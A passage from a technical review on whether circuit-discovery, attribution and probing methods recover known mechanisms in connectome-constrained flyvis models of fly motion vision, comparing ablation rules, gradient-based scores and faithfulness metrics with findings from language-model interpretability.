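The experiment is a useful warning about unfair controls, but we can't learn much from it about trained flyvis models. Dhiman's networks may have learned hardly anything, because they were trained for only 5 or 10 steps, compared with about 250,000 for the released models. If the loss is the usual average over the two coordinates of the direction, a decoder that always output zero would have a loss of 0.5. Each control also left at least two-thirds of the 1.5 million connections unchanged, because it involved only 250,000 swaps of two connections. Dhiman measured loss and overall activity but didn't test whether T4 and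 T5 had realistic tuning.

A network can estimate optic flow well without the fly's exact wiring. Garcia-Duran and colleagues took a network given only which cell types connect, removed connections until it had as many as flyvis, and trained it further. Its error on unseen *Sintel* clips was 2% lower than flyvis's. It had about 1.5 million adjustable parameters, compared with flyvis's 734, so the result is weak evidence about which wiring is better, but it does show that task performance can't be used as a sign of fly-like connections.

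Two short conference papers kept the fly's wiring and changed the training goal. In *Training the Drosophila connectome as an autoencoder* (2025), the network learned to reconstruct its input, and its T4 cells became direction-selective, though with preferred directions that did not all match the fly's. Nishiura (2025) trained a network to predict its next visual input and partly reproduced the selectivity of T4 and T5. The fly's wiring seems to favour direction selectivity under several training goals, but matching the fly's preferred directions has been harder in all of them.

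### What the wiring leaves undetermined

Some of the differences that the wiring allows are harmless. In the flyvis equation, one could double Mi4's resting voltage and the strength of every synapse onto it, then halve the strength of every synapse it makes onto other cells. Synapses between Mi4 cells would keep their original strength because the doubling and halving cancel. Mi4's voltage would be twice as large at every moment, but every other cell type would respond exactly as before. With the same adjustment to the decoder, task performance and every cell's tuning would also stay the same. The swap between Mi4 and Mi9 is more serious because it changes which direction T4c prefers.

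*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) presents a theory of this problem. According to Dhawan's summary, connectivity alone often doesn't determine a network's activity, but adding recordings from a small, well-chosen set of neurons can. The T4c clusters are a small example. When Lappalainen and colleagues kept only the models whose T4c cells preferred upward motion, the remaining models also had the right contrast preferences for Mi4 and Mi9.

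Lappalainen and colleagues argue that wiring is most informative when connections are sparse, because fewer connection strengths are then left to find. They tested this on artificial networks that classify handwritten digits. They trained one network, trained a second from scratch with the same wiring, and compared the activity of corresponding neurons. The median correlation was 0.85 when the networks had 10% of all possible connections and 0.38 when they had 80%. When the second network also had noisy estimates of the first network's connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every level of sparsity.

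One referee doubted that this shows much. In a densely connected network, a neuron's connections hardly distinguish it from its neighbours, so the correlation could be low even if the copy uses the same mechanism with the neurons in different places. And in the version with noisy strengths, training explicitly pulled the copy towards roughly the right answer. The fly's circuit is between the two versions, since synapse counts give only some of the relative strengths.

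A practical way to build a benchmark is to screen the models against recordings from a few cell types and keep the ones that match. Matches on those cell types are then no longer evidence that a model resembles the fly, so benchmark designers should hold back other recorded cell types to test the selected models. Even a model that matched every recording could produce those responses by a different mechanism than the fly does, since T4 cells in flyvis lack the multiplication-like step that Groschner and colleagues found in real T4 cells.

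## Do circuit-discovery methods find the connections that matter?

In flyvis, gradient-based methods give high scores to most of the connections whose removal changes the output most. They rank all the connections accurately only if their calculation assumes the same kind of ablation used to measure the true effects. Even an accurate ranking doesn't give a circuit, because the top-ranked connections cannot produce the behaviour on their own. These findings come from Dhawan, who ablated every class of connection in ten models and compared the measured effects with two methods' estimates.

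### Measuring every connection class

The experiment covers two behaviours. In the forward behaviour, a grating drifts in one direction, and the output $M$ is the decoder's estimate of motion in that direction. In the backward behaviour, a grating with a 30° period steps forward by about 4° and swaps light for dark at every step, and $M$ is the decoder's estimate of backward motion. Like the contrast-swapping stripes in the last section, this pattern looks the same as a grating moving backward in steps of 11°. Both behaviours are therefore ordinary motion detection, so the experiment is narrower than "two behaviours" suggests.

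The effect of ablating connection class $j$ is

$$e_j=\frac{M_{\text{clean}}-M_{\setminus j}}{M_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $M_{\text{clean}}$ is the intact model's output and $M_{\setminus j}$ is the output after the ablation. An effect of 0.3 means that the output fell by 30%. A negative effect means that it rose, and an effect above 1 means that the estimated motion reversed. In six of the ten models, the intact output for the backward behaviour is at most about 2% of the output for the forward one. Dividing by such a small number makes effect sizes hard to compare between models. It doesn't change the ranking within a model, because the same number divides every effect.

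Dhawan used three rules for replacing a connection's current. Zero ablation sets the current to zero. Held-out-mean replacement uses the connection's average current during six other videos, which show ordinary and contrast-swapping gratings stepping in the other three directions. Counterfactual replacement uses the connection's current from the matching frame of the video for the other behaviour.

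Zero ablation and held-out-mean replacement can rank the same connections in opposite orders. Suppose the output rises by one unit for every unit of current. Connection A carries 10 units during the test video and averages 10 during the other videos. Connection B carries 3 units during the test video and averages 1 during the others. Zero ablation gives A an effect of 10 units and B an effect of 3, but held-out-mean replacement gives A an effect of 0 and B an effect of 2. Both results are correct, because A supplies a steady background current that the network needs, while B carries something specific to the test video.

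The flyvis models show the same disagreement. On average, only 6.6 connection classes were in the top 20 under all three rules for the forward behaviour, and 5.3 for the backward one. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, found a similar disagreement in the language model GPT-2, where the rankings from zero and counterfactual ablation had a correlation of 0.59. So the list of connections that matter depends on the replacement rule, and a benchmark has to specify that rule along with the behaviour. Dhawan uses the held-out mean as the main standard.

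Random variation in the simulations is too small to explain these differences. Each model's top 20 contained the same classes in all three runs, and the full rankings correlated at 0.98 or higher between runs.

### Estimating the effects from gradients

Researchers can measure every effect in flyvis because it has only 604 connection classes. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations to test in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Methods for large models therefore estimate the effects from gradients. A connection's gradient is the rate at which the output changes with small changes in the connection's strength. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the connections.

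Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching, which assumes that the output keeps changing at this rate all the way to the ablated value. For zero ablation of a connection with strength $w_j$, the estimated effect is

$$\text{EAP}_j=w_j\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial w_j}$$

If a connection's strength is 3 and the output rises by 2 for every unit of strength, the method predicts that removing the connection will lower the output by 6.

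The prediction fails if the output is a strongly curved function of the strength. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. The gradient at $x=2$ is zero, which suggests that $x$ doesn't matter, but setting $x$ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the path from a baseline to the actual value. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct effect of 1. For the connection strengths in flyvis, the formula is

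$$\text{IG}_j=w_j\int_0^1\frac{\partial M(\alpha w)}{\partial w_j}\,d\alpha$$

Here $w$ stands for all 604 strengths, and $\alpha$ scales them together from zero to their trained values. Dhawan approximates the integral with 20 steps. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) combined the two methods for language models to deal with zero gradients.

Integrated gradients can also be inaccurate when the ground truth comes from removing one connection at a time, because its scores must add up to the difference between the intact network's output and the baseline's. In a chain of four connections whose output is the product of their strengths, removing any one connection eliminates the whole output. Edge attribution patching correctly gives each connection credit for all of it. Integrated gradients gives each connection only a quarter, which may be a sensible way to share credit but underestimates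 the effect of removing that connection.

### What it means to match the score to the ablation

Both formulas above estimate the effect of setting a connection to zero. If the ground truth uses another replacement, the estimate has to account for the current that the replacement puts back. For edge attribution patching, this means subtracting a second term:

$$\text{EAP}_j^{\text{matched}}=w_j\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial w_j}-\Big\langle\frac{\partial M}{\partial x},\,r_j\Big\rangle$$

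Here $x$ is the input current to each neuron and $r_j$ is the replacement current for class $j$. The angle brackets denote the sum of the gradient times the replacement current over every neuron at every moment. In the earlier example, the matched scores for held-out-mean replacement are $10-10=0$ for A and $3-1=2$ for B, which agree with the measured effects.

The matched version of integrated gradients starts from a network in which every connection carries only its replacement current. It then increases all the connection strengths to their trained values while reducing the replacement currents to zero.

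Work on planted circuits provides a precedent for this. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines a tiny transformer that calculates what fraction of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing the connection's signal with the signal from another input therefore changes nothing, but replacing it with zero destroys information the network needs. An earlier benchmark included this connection in the correct circuit, even though the methods it tested used or approximated replacement from other inputs, so the methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues changed the correct circuit to fit that kind of replacement, all three methods recovered it perfectly. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo,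 Li and Chen, 2026) likewise gives separate formulas for zero and mean ablation of features in language models.

### How well the estimates matched the measurements

Dhawan compared the estimates with the measurements in three ways. Precision is the share of a method's top 20 classes that are also in the measured top 20. AUROC is the chance that a random class from the measured top 20 has a higher score than a random class from the other 584, so guessing gives 0.5. The Spearman correlation compares the order of all 604 classes, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

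| Method | Score assumes | Ground truth | AUROC | Precision in top 20 | Spearman, forward | Spearman, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | Zero | Zero | 0.927 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.886 |
| Edge attribution patching | Zero | Held-out mean | 0.933 | 0.485 | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Edge attribution patching | Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.970 | 0.655 | 0.884 | 0.860 |
| Edge attribution patching | Zero | Counterfactual | 0.943 | 0.480 | 0.279 | −0.033 |
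| Edge attribution patching | Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.961 | 0.570 | 0.813 | 0.762 |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | Zero | 0.936 | 0.473 | 0.777 | 0.614 |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | Held-out mean | 0.918 | 0.440 | 0.122 | 0.007 |
| Integrated gradients | Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.947 | 0.505 | 0.565 | 0.385 |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | Counterfactual | 0.927 | 0.453 | 0.218 | −0.061 |
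| Integrated gradients | Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.948 | 0.490 | 0.638 | 0.118 |

Matching edge attribution patching to held-out-mean replacement raised its average Spearman correlation over the two behaviours from 0.126 to 0.872, measured against the effects of that ablation. Its AUROC was high with or without matching. The unmatched score was a good estimate of the effects of zero ablation instead, with a correlation of about 0.9.

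AUROC only compares the top 20 classes with the other 584, so it can be high even when the rest of the ranking is almost random. A score that put the correct 20 classes first and shuffled the others would have an AUROC of 1 but a Spearman correlation of only about 0.10.

A method with a high AUROC can also rank many unimportant classes near the top, because they greatly outnumber the important ones. On average, a class in the measured top 20 has about 39 classes from outside the top 20 ranked above it at an AUROC of 0.933, and about 18 at 0.970. This is why precision rises from 0.485 to 0.655, or from about 10 correct classes in the top 20 to about 13, even though the change in AUROC looks small.

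The unmatched score does poorly even among connections that matter. When Dhawan restricted the comparison to classes from the measured top 100s, the correlation was still only 0.132 for the unmatched score, compared with 0.783 for the matched one.

A high Spearman correlation doesn't show that the estimated sizes are right either. If a method doubled every effect, or squared every positive one, the order would stay the same. Syed and colleagues had already seen this problem with their own method, which ranked connections well but estimated the sizes of their effects poorly. In a small language model, its estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the measured effects and tended to be about twice as large. Yet across three tasks, it was better overall than its main rival at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand.

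Integrated gradients did worse than edge attribution patching on most of these measures, and its matched correlation for the backward behaviour under counterfactual replacement was only 0.118. This may be partly because of how it divides credit along chains. Dhawan points out that integrated gradients changes all 604 connections together along its path, while the ground truth comes from changing one at a time, but doesn't test whether this difference caused the errors.

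The results are encouraging for researchers who want a shortlist. Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution to choose candidates and then measuring their effects directly. Doing this in flyvis with the top 40 classes from matched edge attribution patching would have found 82% of the top 20s by measured effect. Matched integrated gradients would have found 68%. Dhawan had predicted an AUROC of 0.75 or less for the backward behaviour in at least six of the ten models, but the averages were 0.94 to 0.95, so the good scores don't seem to come from an experiment designed to favour the methods.

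The evidence comes from only ten models, all with the same architecture. Flyvis neurons add up their inputs and rectify the sum, which may suit gradient estimates better than the attention mechanism in language models does. Kramár and colleagues found that attention can saturate, so that a small change has no effect but a large one does. Gradient estimates then miss important components.

### Why a ranking is not a circuit

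A circuit has to reproduce the behaviour without the rest of the network. To test this, Dhawan kept the top-ranked connection classes, set all the others to zero and showed the model eight videos of gratings, covering two kinds of pattern that each moved in four directions. The reduced model matched the full model on a video if its motion estimate was within 45° of the full model's and between half and twice as strong, and if its overall activity stayed below five times the full model's. A set of connections passed if the reduced model matched on at least six of the eight videos.

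Sets ranked by integrated gradients needed a median of 320 of the network's 604 classes to pass, and sets ranked by edge attribution patching needed all 604. The smallest and largest results that Dhawan reports for each ranking are also 80, 160, 320 or 604, so the test probably doubled the set size at each step, and the smallest set that passes could have well under 320 classes.

Sets chosen by ranking the measured effects also needed a median of 320 classes. Better attribution can't solve the problem, because even perfect estimates of every single-connection effect would give the same ranking.

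Removing one connection from an intact network is very different from removing several hundred at once. Kramár and colleagues compare methods, some of which assume that the effect of removing a group is roughly the sum of the separate effects. In the chain of four connections, each separate effect is 100%, so the sum is an impossible 400%. In the OR network, where each node backs up the other, the sum is zero, even though removing both nodes has an effect. A method could therefore match the result of removing each connection alone, score perfectly in the table and still miss such backups.

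Background currents probably add to the difficulty. Many flyvis neurons may need a steady input to stay above zero, where they can send signals. If zero ablation removes hundreds of these inputs, the remaining connections may have no signals to transmit. Replacing the missing currents with held-out means would disrupt the network less, but Dhawan doesn't report that test for these sets.

Dhawan also searched for small circuits directly. Starting with no connections, a greedy search added whichever class most increased the number of videos reproduced, choosing from a pool of classes with the largest individual effects. It did not find a passing set of 60 or fewer classes in any of the ten models. A small circuit might still exist, because a class that is useful only in combination with others may not improve the score when the search adds it alone. A backup connection with no effect of its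 own might not be in the pool.

Other studies may have found smaller circuits partly because they define a circuit less strictly. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, most studies select components and keep all their outgoing connections. This can make a circuit look better than it is, because its components can use connections that the method never identified. Dhawan kept only the connection classes on the list. A search over whole cell types uses larger units and can give a different answer.

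### Circuits with no input

Dhawan did find very small circuits when each missing current was replaced with its average during the same video in the intact model, rather than with zero. With this rule, greedy search found a passing set in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connection classes.

In 13 of the 16 circuits, no path of connections led from the photoreceptors to the cells that the decoder reads, so these circuits could not have been detecting anything. Yet with each of them, the reduced model still gave the right direction for at least six of the eight videos.

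The replacement currents carried the information. Suppose a connection to one of the decoder's input cells carries an average of 8 units during rightward motion and 2 during leftward motion. If the researcher replaces its current with the average from the same video, the cell still receives 8 units for rightward motion and 2 for leftward. The intact network has already computed the direction, and the replacement current carries that result to the decoder. Replacing the current with 5 units for both videos would remove the difference.

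Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement value is statistically independent of the input, and partial if it can depend on the input. Whether ablating with an average is total depends on which inputs go into the average. For the eight videos, ablating with the held-out mean is total if the researcher uses the same value for all of them, whereas ablating with the same-video mean is partial.

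The leak affected measurements of single connections much less. For each behaviour, the top 20 classes under same-video means and under held-out means had about 16 in common. This makes sense because ablating one class replaces only one current, while testing a five-class circuit replaces 599. A replacement rule can therefore look fairly harmless in single ablations and still ruin a test of a whole circuit.

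Even so, the leak seems to have contributed to one false finding, that the methods were especially likely to miss important connections that were inhibitory. With same-video means as the ground truth, inhibitory connections made up 56% of the important connections missed by integrated gradients and 63% of those missed by edge attribution patching, compared with about 48% of important connections overall. This pattern fitted a prediction Dhawan had recorded in advance. With held-out means and matched scores, the figures were 44% and 50%, close to the 43–46% of important connections that were inhibitory. Both the ground truth and the scores changed between the two comparisons, so it's unclear how much of the original pattern came from the leak.

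Checking whether a proposed circuit connects the input to the output requires no simulation, and it would have shown that most of these sets do not. The check can't rule out leakage in the other three, because a circuit can contain a path from input to output even if its answer comes from the replacement currents.

### Scores with no upper limit

A poorly chosen measure of faithfulness can also make very small circuits look sufficient. Dhawan tried dividing the reduced model's output by the full model's output on a single video and accepting any set of connection classes with a ratio above 0.8. Greedy search found sets of two to eight classes that passed, but on the eight-video test these sets reproduced the full model's output on at most two videos.

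The test sets no upper limit on the ratio, so a set passes even if its output is three times as strong as the intact network's. Such errors were common, with ratios ranging from below 0 to above 3 for the high-ranked sets and sometimes exceeding 1,000 as Dhawan varied the number of connections. Removing most of a network also removes much of the inhibition that limits its activity, and when the intact output is small, even a modest error makes the ratio very large. Using only one video also allows a set that always signals rightward motion to pass if the motion in the video is rightward.

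Benchmarks for language models face the same choice between one-sided and two-sided scores. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ as

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ measures the preference for the correct answer over an alternative, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated. A circuit that behaves exactly like the full network has $f=1$. For a method that produces circuits $C_k$ containing different fractions $k$ of the network's connections, they calculate two scores:

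$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1\big|1-f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that perform better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) increases with any difference from the full network, so lower is better. If $f$ were 3 at every size, CPR would be 3, which is better than a perfect copy's score of 1, but CMD would be 2, which is worse than a perfect copy's score of 0.

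CPR is reasonable for finding components that help with a task. But *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests using CMD when the aim is to explain the full algorithm, including any unwanted behaviour. A motion benchmark has the same aim, so it needs a two-sided score.

Even a two-sided score can hide errors if it averages over inputs. Miller and colleagues examined a well-known GPT-2 circuit that recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right answer on average, and found individual prompts where it recovered tens of thousands of percent. The eight-video test is safer because overshooting on one video cannot make up for falling short on another.

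## Is there a single motion circuit to find?

The connection searches in the last section found no small circuit in flyvis. Dhawan also searched over whole cell types and found small sets that passed a test, but the sets differed between models. If each model has its own circuit, a benchmark can use a separate answer key for each model. But if one model contains several circuits that each do the job, a benchmark whose key lists only one of them will mark correct answers wrong.

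### Silencing T4 and T5

Dhawan silenced the output of all eight T4 and T5 subtypes in each of the 50 models and repeated the eight-video test from the last section. In 40 models, the motion estimate matched the intact model's on at most two videos. That is no better than guessing, since a random direction falls within 45° of the right one a quarter of the time, or on about two of the eight videos. Eight models matched on three or four videos, and two still passed with six. Dhawan had predicted that every model would match on two or fewer.

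Removing T4 and T5 takes away eight of the 34 unit types that the decoder reads, so the result does not establish that the 40 models need those cells to compute motion. A decoder trained with all 34 signals may give poor estimates without those eight, even if the remaining cells still carry the direction of motion. One way to separate the effect on the decoder from the effect on the rest of the network would be to block the signals that T4 and T5 send to other neurons while letting the decoder still read T4 and T5.

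The loss of decoder inputs exaggerates how much a model depends on T4 and T5, so the two models that still passed are easier to interpret than those that failed. In these two, information about direction must reach the decoder through other cells. A method that rated T4 and T5 as dispensable in them would be right, even though the fly's direction selectivity begins in T4 and T5.

### Which cells does the tuning of T4 and T5 need?

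To take the decoder out of the test, Dhawan measured the tuning of T4 and T5 directly. The measure is the direction selectivity index,

$$\text{DSI}=\frac{R_{\text{pref}}-R_{\text{null}}}{|R_{\text{pref}}|+|R_{\text{null}}|}$$

where $R_{\text{pref}}$ is a cell's response to a grating moving in its preferred direction and $R_{\text{null}}$ is its response to one moving the opposite way. After silencing part of the network, a subtype passes if its index is at least half its value in the intact model and its preferred direction has moved by no more than 45°. A set of cell types passes if at least six of the eight subtypes do. The comparison is with the model's own tuning, so a T4c cell that wrongly prefers downward motion passes by continuing to prefer it.

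Dhawan first tested the textbook pathway, which consists of the photoreceptors, the relay cells L1 to L5, T4 and T5, and the inputs to T4 and T5 listed in the earlier dendrite table. With almost everything else silent, only 4 of the 50 models passed, and in 14 models no subtype passed. Dhawan had expected at least seven of the first ten models to pass, but only one did.

The textbook inputs are still far better than arbitrary ones. Dhawan made 1,000 random sets by replacing those inputs with an equal number of other cell types. No subtype passed in 989 of the sets, and only one passed in each of the other 11. So the textbook cells matter, but they are rarely enough on their own. The missing cells may help compute motion, or they may only supply background currents that keep the textbook cells active.

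A greedy search did better. Starting from the photoreceptors, L1 to L5, T4 and T5, it found a passing set within 15 additions in 25 of the 50 models, and the median among those 25 was seven additions. All 25 sets included Mi1, and 23 included TmY15, which is not in the textbook pathway. CT1 was in 20, Mi4 in 17 and Mi9 in 16. The other additions varied between models.

The other 25 models must also contain passing sets, because the intact network passes by definition. The search may have chosen the wrong additions, or those models may need more than 15. Dhawan found no sign that the models where the search succeeded were better at the task.

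### How small are the successful sets?

Adding a cell type switches on all of its outgoing connection classes, so a set of four types can contain about a hundred classes. The search succeeded in six of the first ten models. Dhawan removed the classes that the added types had brought in, one at a time, for as long as the set still passed.

| Model | Cell types added | Connection classes added | Classes left after pruning | Subtypes passing with a check on response size |
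|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 4 | 101 | 13 | 5 |
| 003 | 4 | 71 | 14 | 6 |
| 004 | 9 | 153 | 26 | 5 |
| 005 | 6 | 120 | 18 | 7 |
| 007 | 9 | 117 | 31 | 4 |
| 009 | 9 | 164 | 15 | 1 |

Pruning left only 13 to 31 of the added classes. Each full set also includes the starting cells' 184 classes, so it still contains about a third of the network's 604 classes.

The pruned sets also show that a search can miss a circuit. When Dhawan added connection classes one at a time with the same tuning target, no model passed within 60 additions, even though six of those models had pruned sets that passed with at most 31 added classes.

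None of the pruned sets is likely to be unique. In 455 of the 615 pruning steps, numerical noise made the choice of what to remove ambiguous, so another run could easily end with a different set. Each final set is minimal only in the sense that removing any one of its remaining added classes makes it fail.

The last column of the table concerns a weakness in the test, which is that a cell can pass even when its response has almost vanished. If a cell in the intact model responds with 10 units in its preferred direction and 2 in the opposite one, its index is 0.67. If it responds with 0.1 and 0 in the reduced model, the index rises to 1 and the cell passes. Dhawan therefore also required the difference between the two responses to stay between half and twice its original value. With this requirement, only two of the six cell-type sets still had six passing subtypes. Dhawan did not repeat this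 check on the pruned sets, so we don't know how many of them would pass.

### Several circuits in one network

The flyvis models are different networks, so it is not very surprising that they work differently. The XOR experiment by Méloux and colleagues is more troubling for a benchmark, because it found many valid explanations of a single network. They then repeated the count on networks of different sizes, treating each consistent logic-gate reading of each perfect circuit as one explanation. No network had exactly one explanation. The median was 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer and 910,000 with five. The second figure is an undercount because they searched only the sparser circuits.

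Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that simplicity should decide the matter, since one extra node is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

Training a network on more tasks did reduce the number of explanations. The number fell with each logic gate added to the network's training, up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected this because they reasoned that a network with more tasks has to use its neurons more efficiently. Flyvis was trained on only one task. If the same pattern holds for Flyvis, training it on several visual tasks might leave fewer possible circuits, which would make it a better test network.

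Language models show something similar on a small scale. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) used questions that take two steps to answer. In one, the model has to work out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba before it can answer "Scar". For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the activations they have when the model answers only the first step. This usually made the model prefer the first step's answer, such as "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

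The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in a third. Across the three models, the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This happened more often when the model's confidence in its answer was low, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for low confidence after looking at some of the results. These results show that interventions can be interchangeable, but not that whole mechanisms are, because a set of neurons that can switch an answer is much less than a circuit that can produce one.

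### Degeneracy in animals

Biologists call it degeneracy when different structures perform the same function. A standard example is the pyloric rhythm, a repeating three-part pattern that a small group of neurons sends to muscles in a lobster's stomach. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated this circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths and each neuron five or six possible versions, and ran all 20,250,000 combinations.

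In 452,516 of the simulated circuits, all 15 measurements of the rhythm fell within the range recorded from 99 real lobsters. Across these circuits, six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from the LP neuron to the PY neurons, was almost always weak or absent, and it is weak in real lobsters too.

Only about 2% of the parameter combinations worked, so the parameters are heavily constrained. Whether they work depends on how they combine, since a change in one can make up for a change in another. The T4c clusters in flyvis, where Mi4 and Mi9 swap roles, look like an example of this.

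How much real animals vary is less certain. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a database of simulated circuits can establish how nervous systems are built. Prinz and colleagues cite measurements in which membrane currents in the same identified neuron differed severalfold between animals. These measurements support substantial variation, but not necessarily the full range in the simulations. The simulations are more relevant to a benchmark built on artificial networks, because training can arrive at any parameters that work.

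### Does the circuit depend on the task?

Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, studied how the set of neurons sufficient for a behaviour changes with the behaviour and the error allowed. Their main example is a simulation of the fly's walking circuit, so it is not direct evidence about motion vision. Other researchers had already reduced the simulation from 4,604 neurons to 148: one that receives the stimulus, 144 motor neurons and three interneurons in between.

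Whether the circuit is unique depends on how much loss of rhythm the researcher permits. The 148 neurons produced a walking rhythm for all 32 new random draws of the model's parameters. Removing any of the three interneurons destroyed the rhythm, and so did replacing one with its counterpart on the other side of the body, which suggests a single circuit. But when Mahdavi and colleagues doubled the permitted loss from 0.05 to 0.10, they found at least two alternative sets of about the same size. One of them used a fourth interneuron in place of one of the original three.

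Mahdavi and colleagues also changed the task. The original task requires a strong average rhythm across the active motor neurons, while the new one requires enough individual motor neurons to oscillate. The best set they found had ten interneurons for the original task and four for the new one. Only three of the 11 interneurons appeared in both sets. They conclude that the two tasks need largely different neurons.

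That conclusion is hard to accept as it stands, because the published circuit performs the original task with only three interneurons. Most of the ten were therefore unnecessary, and some of the difference between the sets may only reflect where the search stopped. Two of the three published interneurons are also in the four-neuron set. The new task is easier too, since about one oscillating motor neuron satisfies it. Running the published circuit on the new task would be a more direct test.

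There is a little evidence from flyvis that the choice of test matters. Dhawan also searched for cell types that would preserve the decoder's output. The resulting sets matched the intact model on at most four of the eight videos and preserved the tuning of none of the T4 and T5 subtypes. A set of cell types can therefore partly pass the decoder test and completely fail the tuning test. But because none of these sets fully passed the decoder test, they don't show that two successful circuits would differ.

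### What a benchmark could score instead

One response is to accept any circuit that works. In flyvis, this test would be hard to pass by chance, because a random set of cell types almost never keeps even one subtype's tuning, though the enormous counts in the XOR networks make the standard sound too lenient. It would also be fair to methods whose answers vary, since there is no reason to call either of two working circuits an error. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples used for circuit discovery with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.

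However, the definition of "works" has to be strict. Without the check on response size, a benchmark would have accepted all six of Dhawan's cell-type sets instead of two. The definition also has to penalise unneeded parts, because the whole network always works. One of the searches in *ApproxBrain* returned 221 neurons, 73 of which did nothing. Requiring every part to be necessary would exclude such neurons, but in the OR network from the first section it would also accept the circuit containing only $A$ and reject the real mechanism, which contains both nodes.

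Another response is to score only what the circuits in an ensemble share. In flyvis, the 25 successful sets share only one cell type, Mi1, besides the cells that the search started with, so a method could get a perfect score by always naming Mi1. The list would also change with the test. When Dhawan silenced one cell type at a time in ten models, Mi4 was among the ten most influential types in every model, but eight of the 25 successful sets don't include it.

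A shared component may also do different jobs in different models, as Mi4 and Mi9 do in the upward and downward models. In the lobster simulations, the clearest similarity among the working circuits was that one synapse was weak, and a list of important connections would leave that synapse out. Some shared components are also not specific to one task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that language-model circuits made of large components are consistent across examples of a task, but that circuits for unrelated tasks contain largely the same components. The features an ensemble shares are useful evidence about what the fly's wiring favours, but they are a poor standard for grading an explanation of one trained network, because grading by them would penalise a method for correctly finding what is unusual about that network.

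The evidence best supports scoring predictions about new interventions. A model may have many valid circuits, but its T4c cells will respond in only one way if someone silences Mi4 and shows the model a bright edge moving down. Neuroscientists use the same approach. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* notes that perturbations can reveal differences between circuits that otherwise seem identical. For example, the claim that Mi4's inhibition makes T4c prefer upward motion predicts that silencing Mi4 will strengthen the response to downward motion relative to upward motion. This claim could pass in a model whose T4c cells prefer upward motion, but if they prefer downward motion, it is wrong even without silencing Mi4.

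Testing an explanation on new inputs can miss a mistake that a different kind of intervention reveals, as another of Yavuz's experiments shows. Setting 12 neurons in a small language model to zero reduced its preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, and the effect was nearly as large on ten new questions. The neurons do not carry the names of the capitals, although both results fit that explanation. Their activity was nearly the same for every question, and giving them their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing.

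Predictions cannot always single out one explanation. Both candidate algorithms for the XOR network passed Méloux and colleagues' intervention tests. But a grader who scores predictions can give equal marks to explanations that predict equally well. A harder problem is that many methods produce only a ranked list, which doesn't predict the effect of removing two components at once. The benchmark would need a fixed rule for turning each list into predictions. The obvious rule would be to add the components' separate effects, but it would miss backups like those in the OR network.

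Silencing components in pairs would expose such backups, and in flyvis this takes fewer measurements with cell types than with connection classes. The model has 65 types of unit, which make 2,080 pairs. Silencing every pair in all 50 models would take 104,000 measurements for one behaviour, fewer than Dhawan made for single connection classes. The benchmark's designers could keep the results private until they had received each method's predictions.

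## Would probes, receptive-field mapping and sparse features reveal the mechanism?

Circuit searches identify the parts of a network that matter for a behaviour. Probes and sparse autoencoders show what the network's activity represents. Receptive-field mapping, an older method from neuroscience, shows which pattern of light drives a particular cell. Few researchers have tried these methods on flyvis, but the mathematics of motion is explicit enough that we can predict much of what the methods would find.

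### A linear readout of moving gratings

Suppose a researcher fits a linear probe directly to raw video. Each clip shows a sine grating drifting left or right at a fixed speed, with a random starting phase. The probe is a weighted sum of the contrast at every point in every frame. The researcher chooses the weights by least squares to predict +1 for rightward motion and −1 for leftward motion.

Because the phase is random, every point in every frame is light as often as it is dark, whichever way the grating drifts. The contrast at each point is therefore uncorrelated with direction, so least squares sets all the weights to zero. The probe therefore outputs 0 for every clip and explains none of the variance in direction. Clark and Fitzgerald describe this limitation, which arises because a weighted sum contains no products of two signals.

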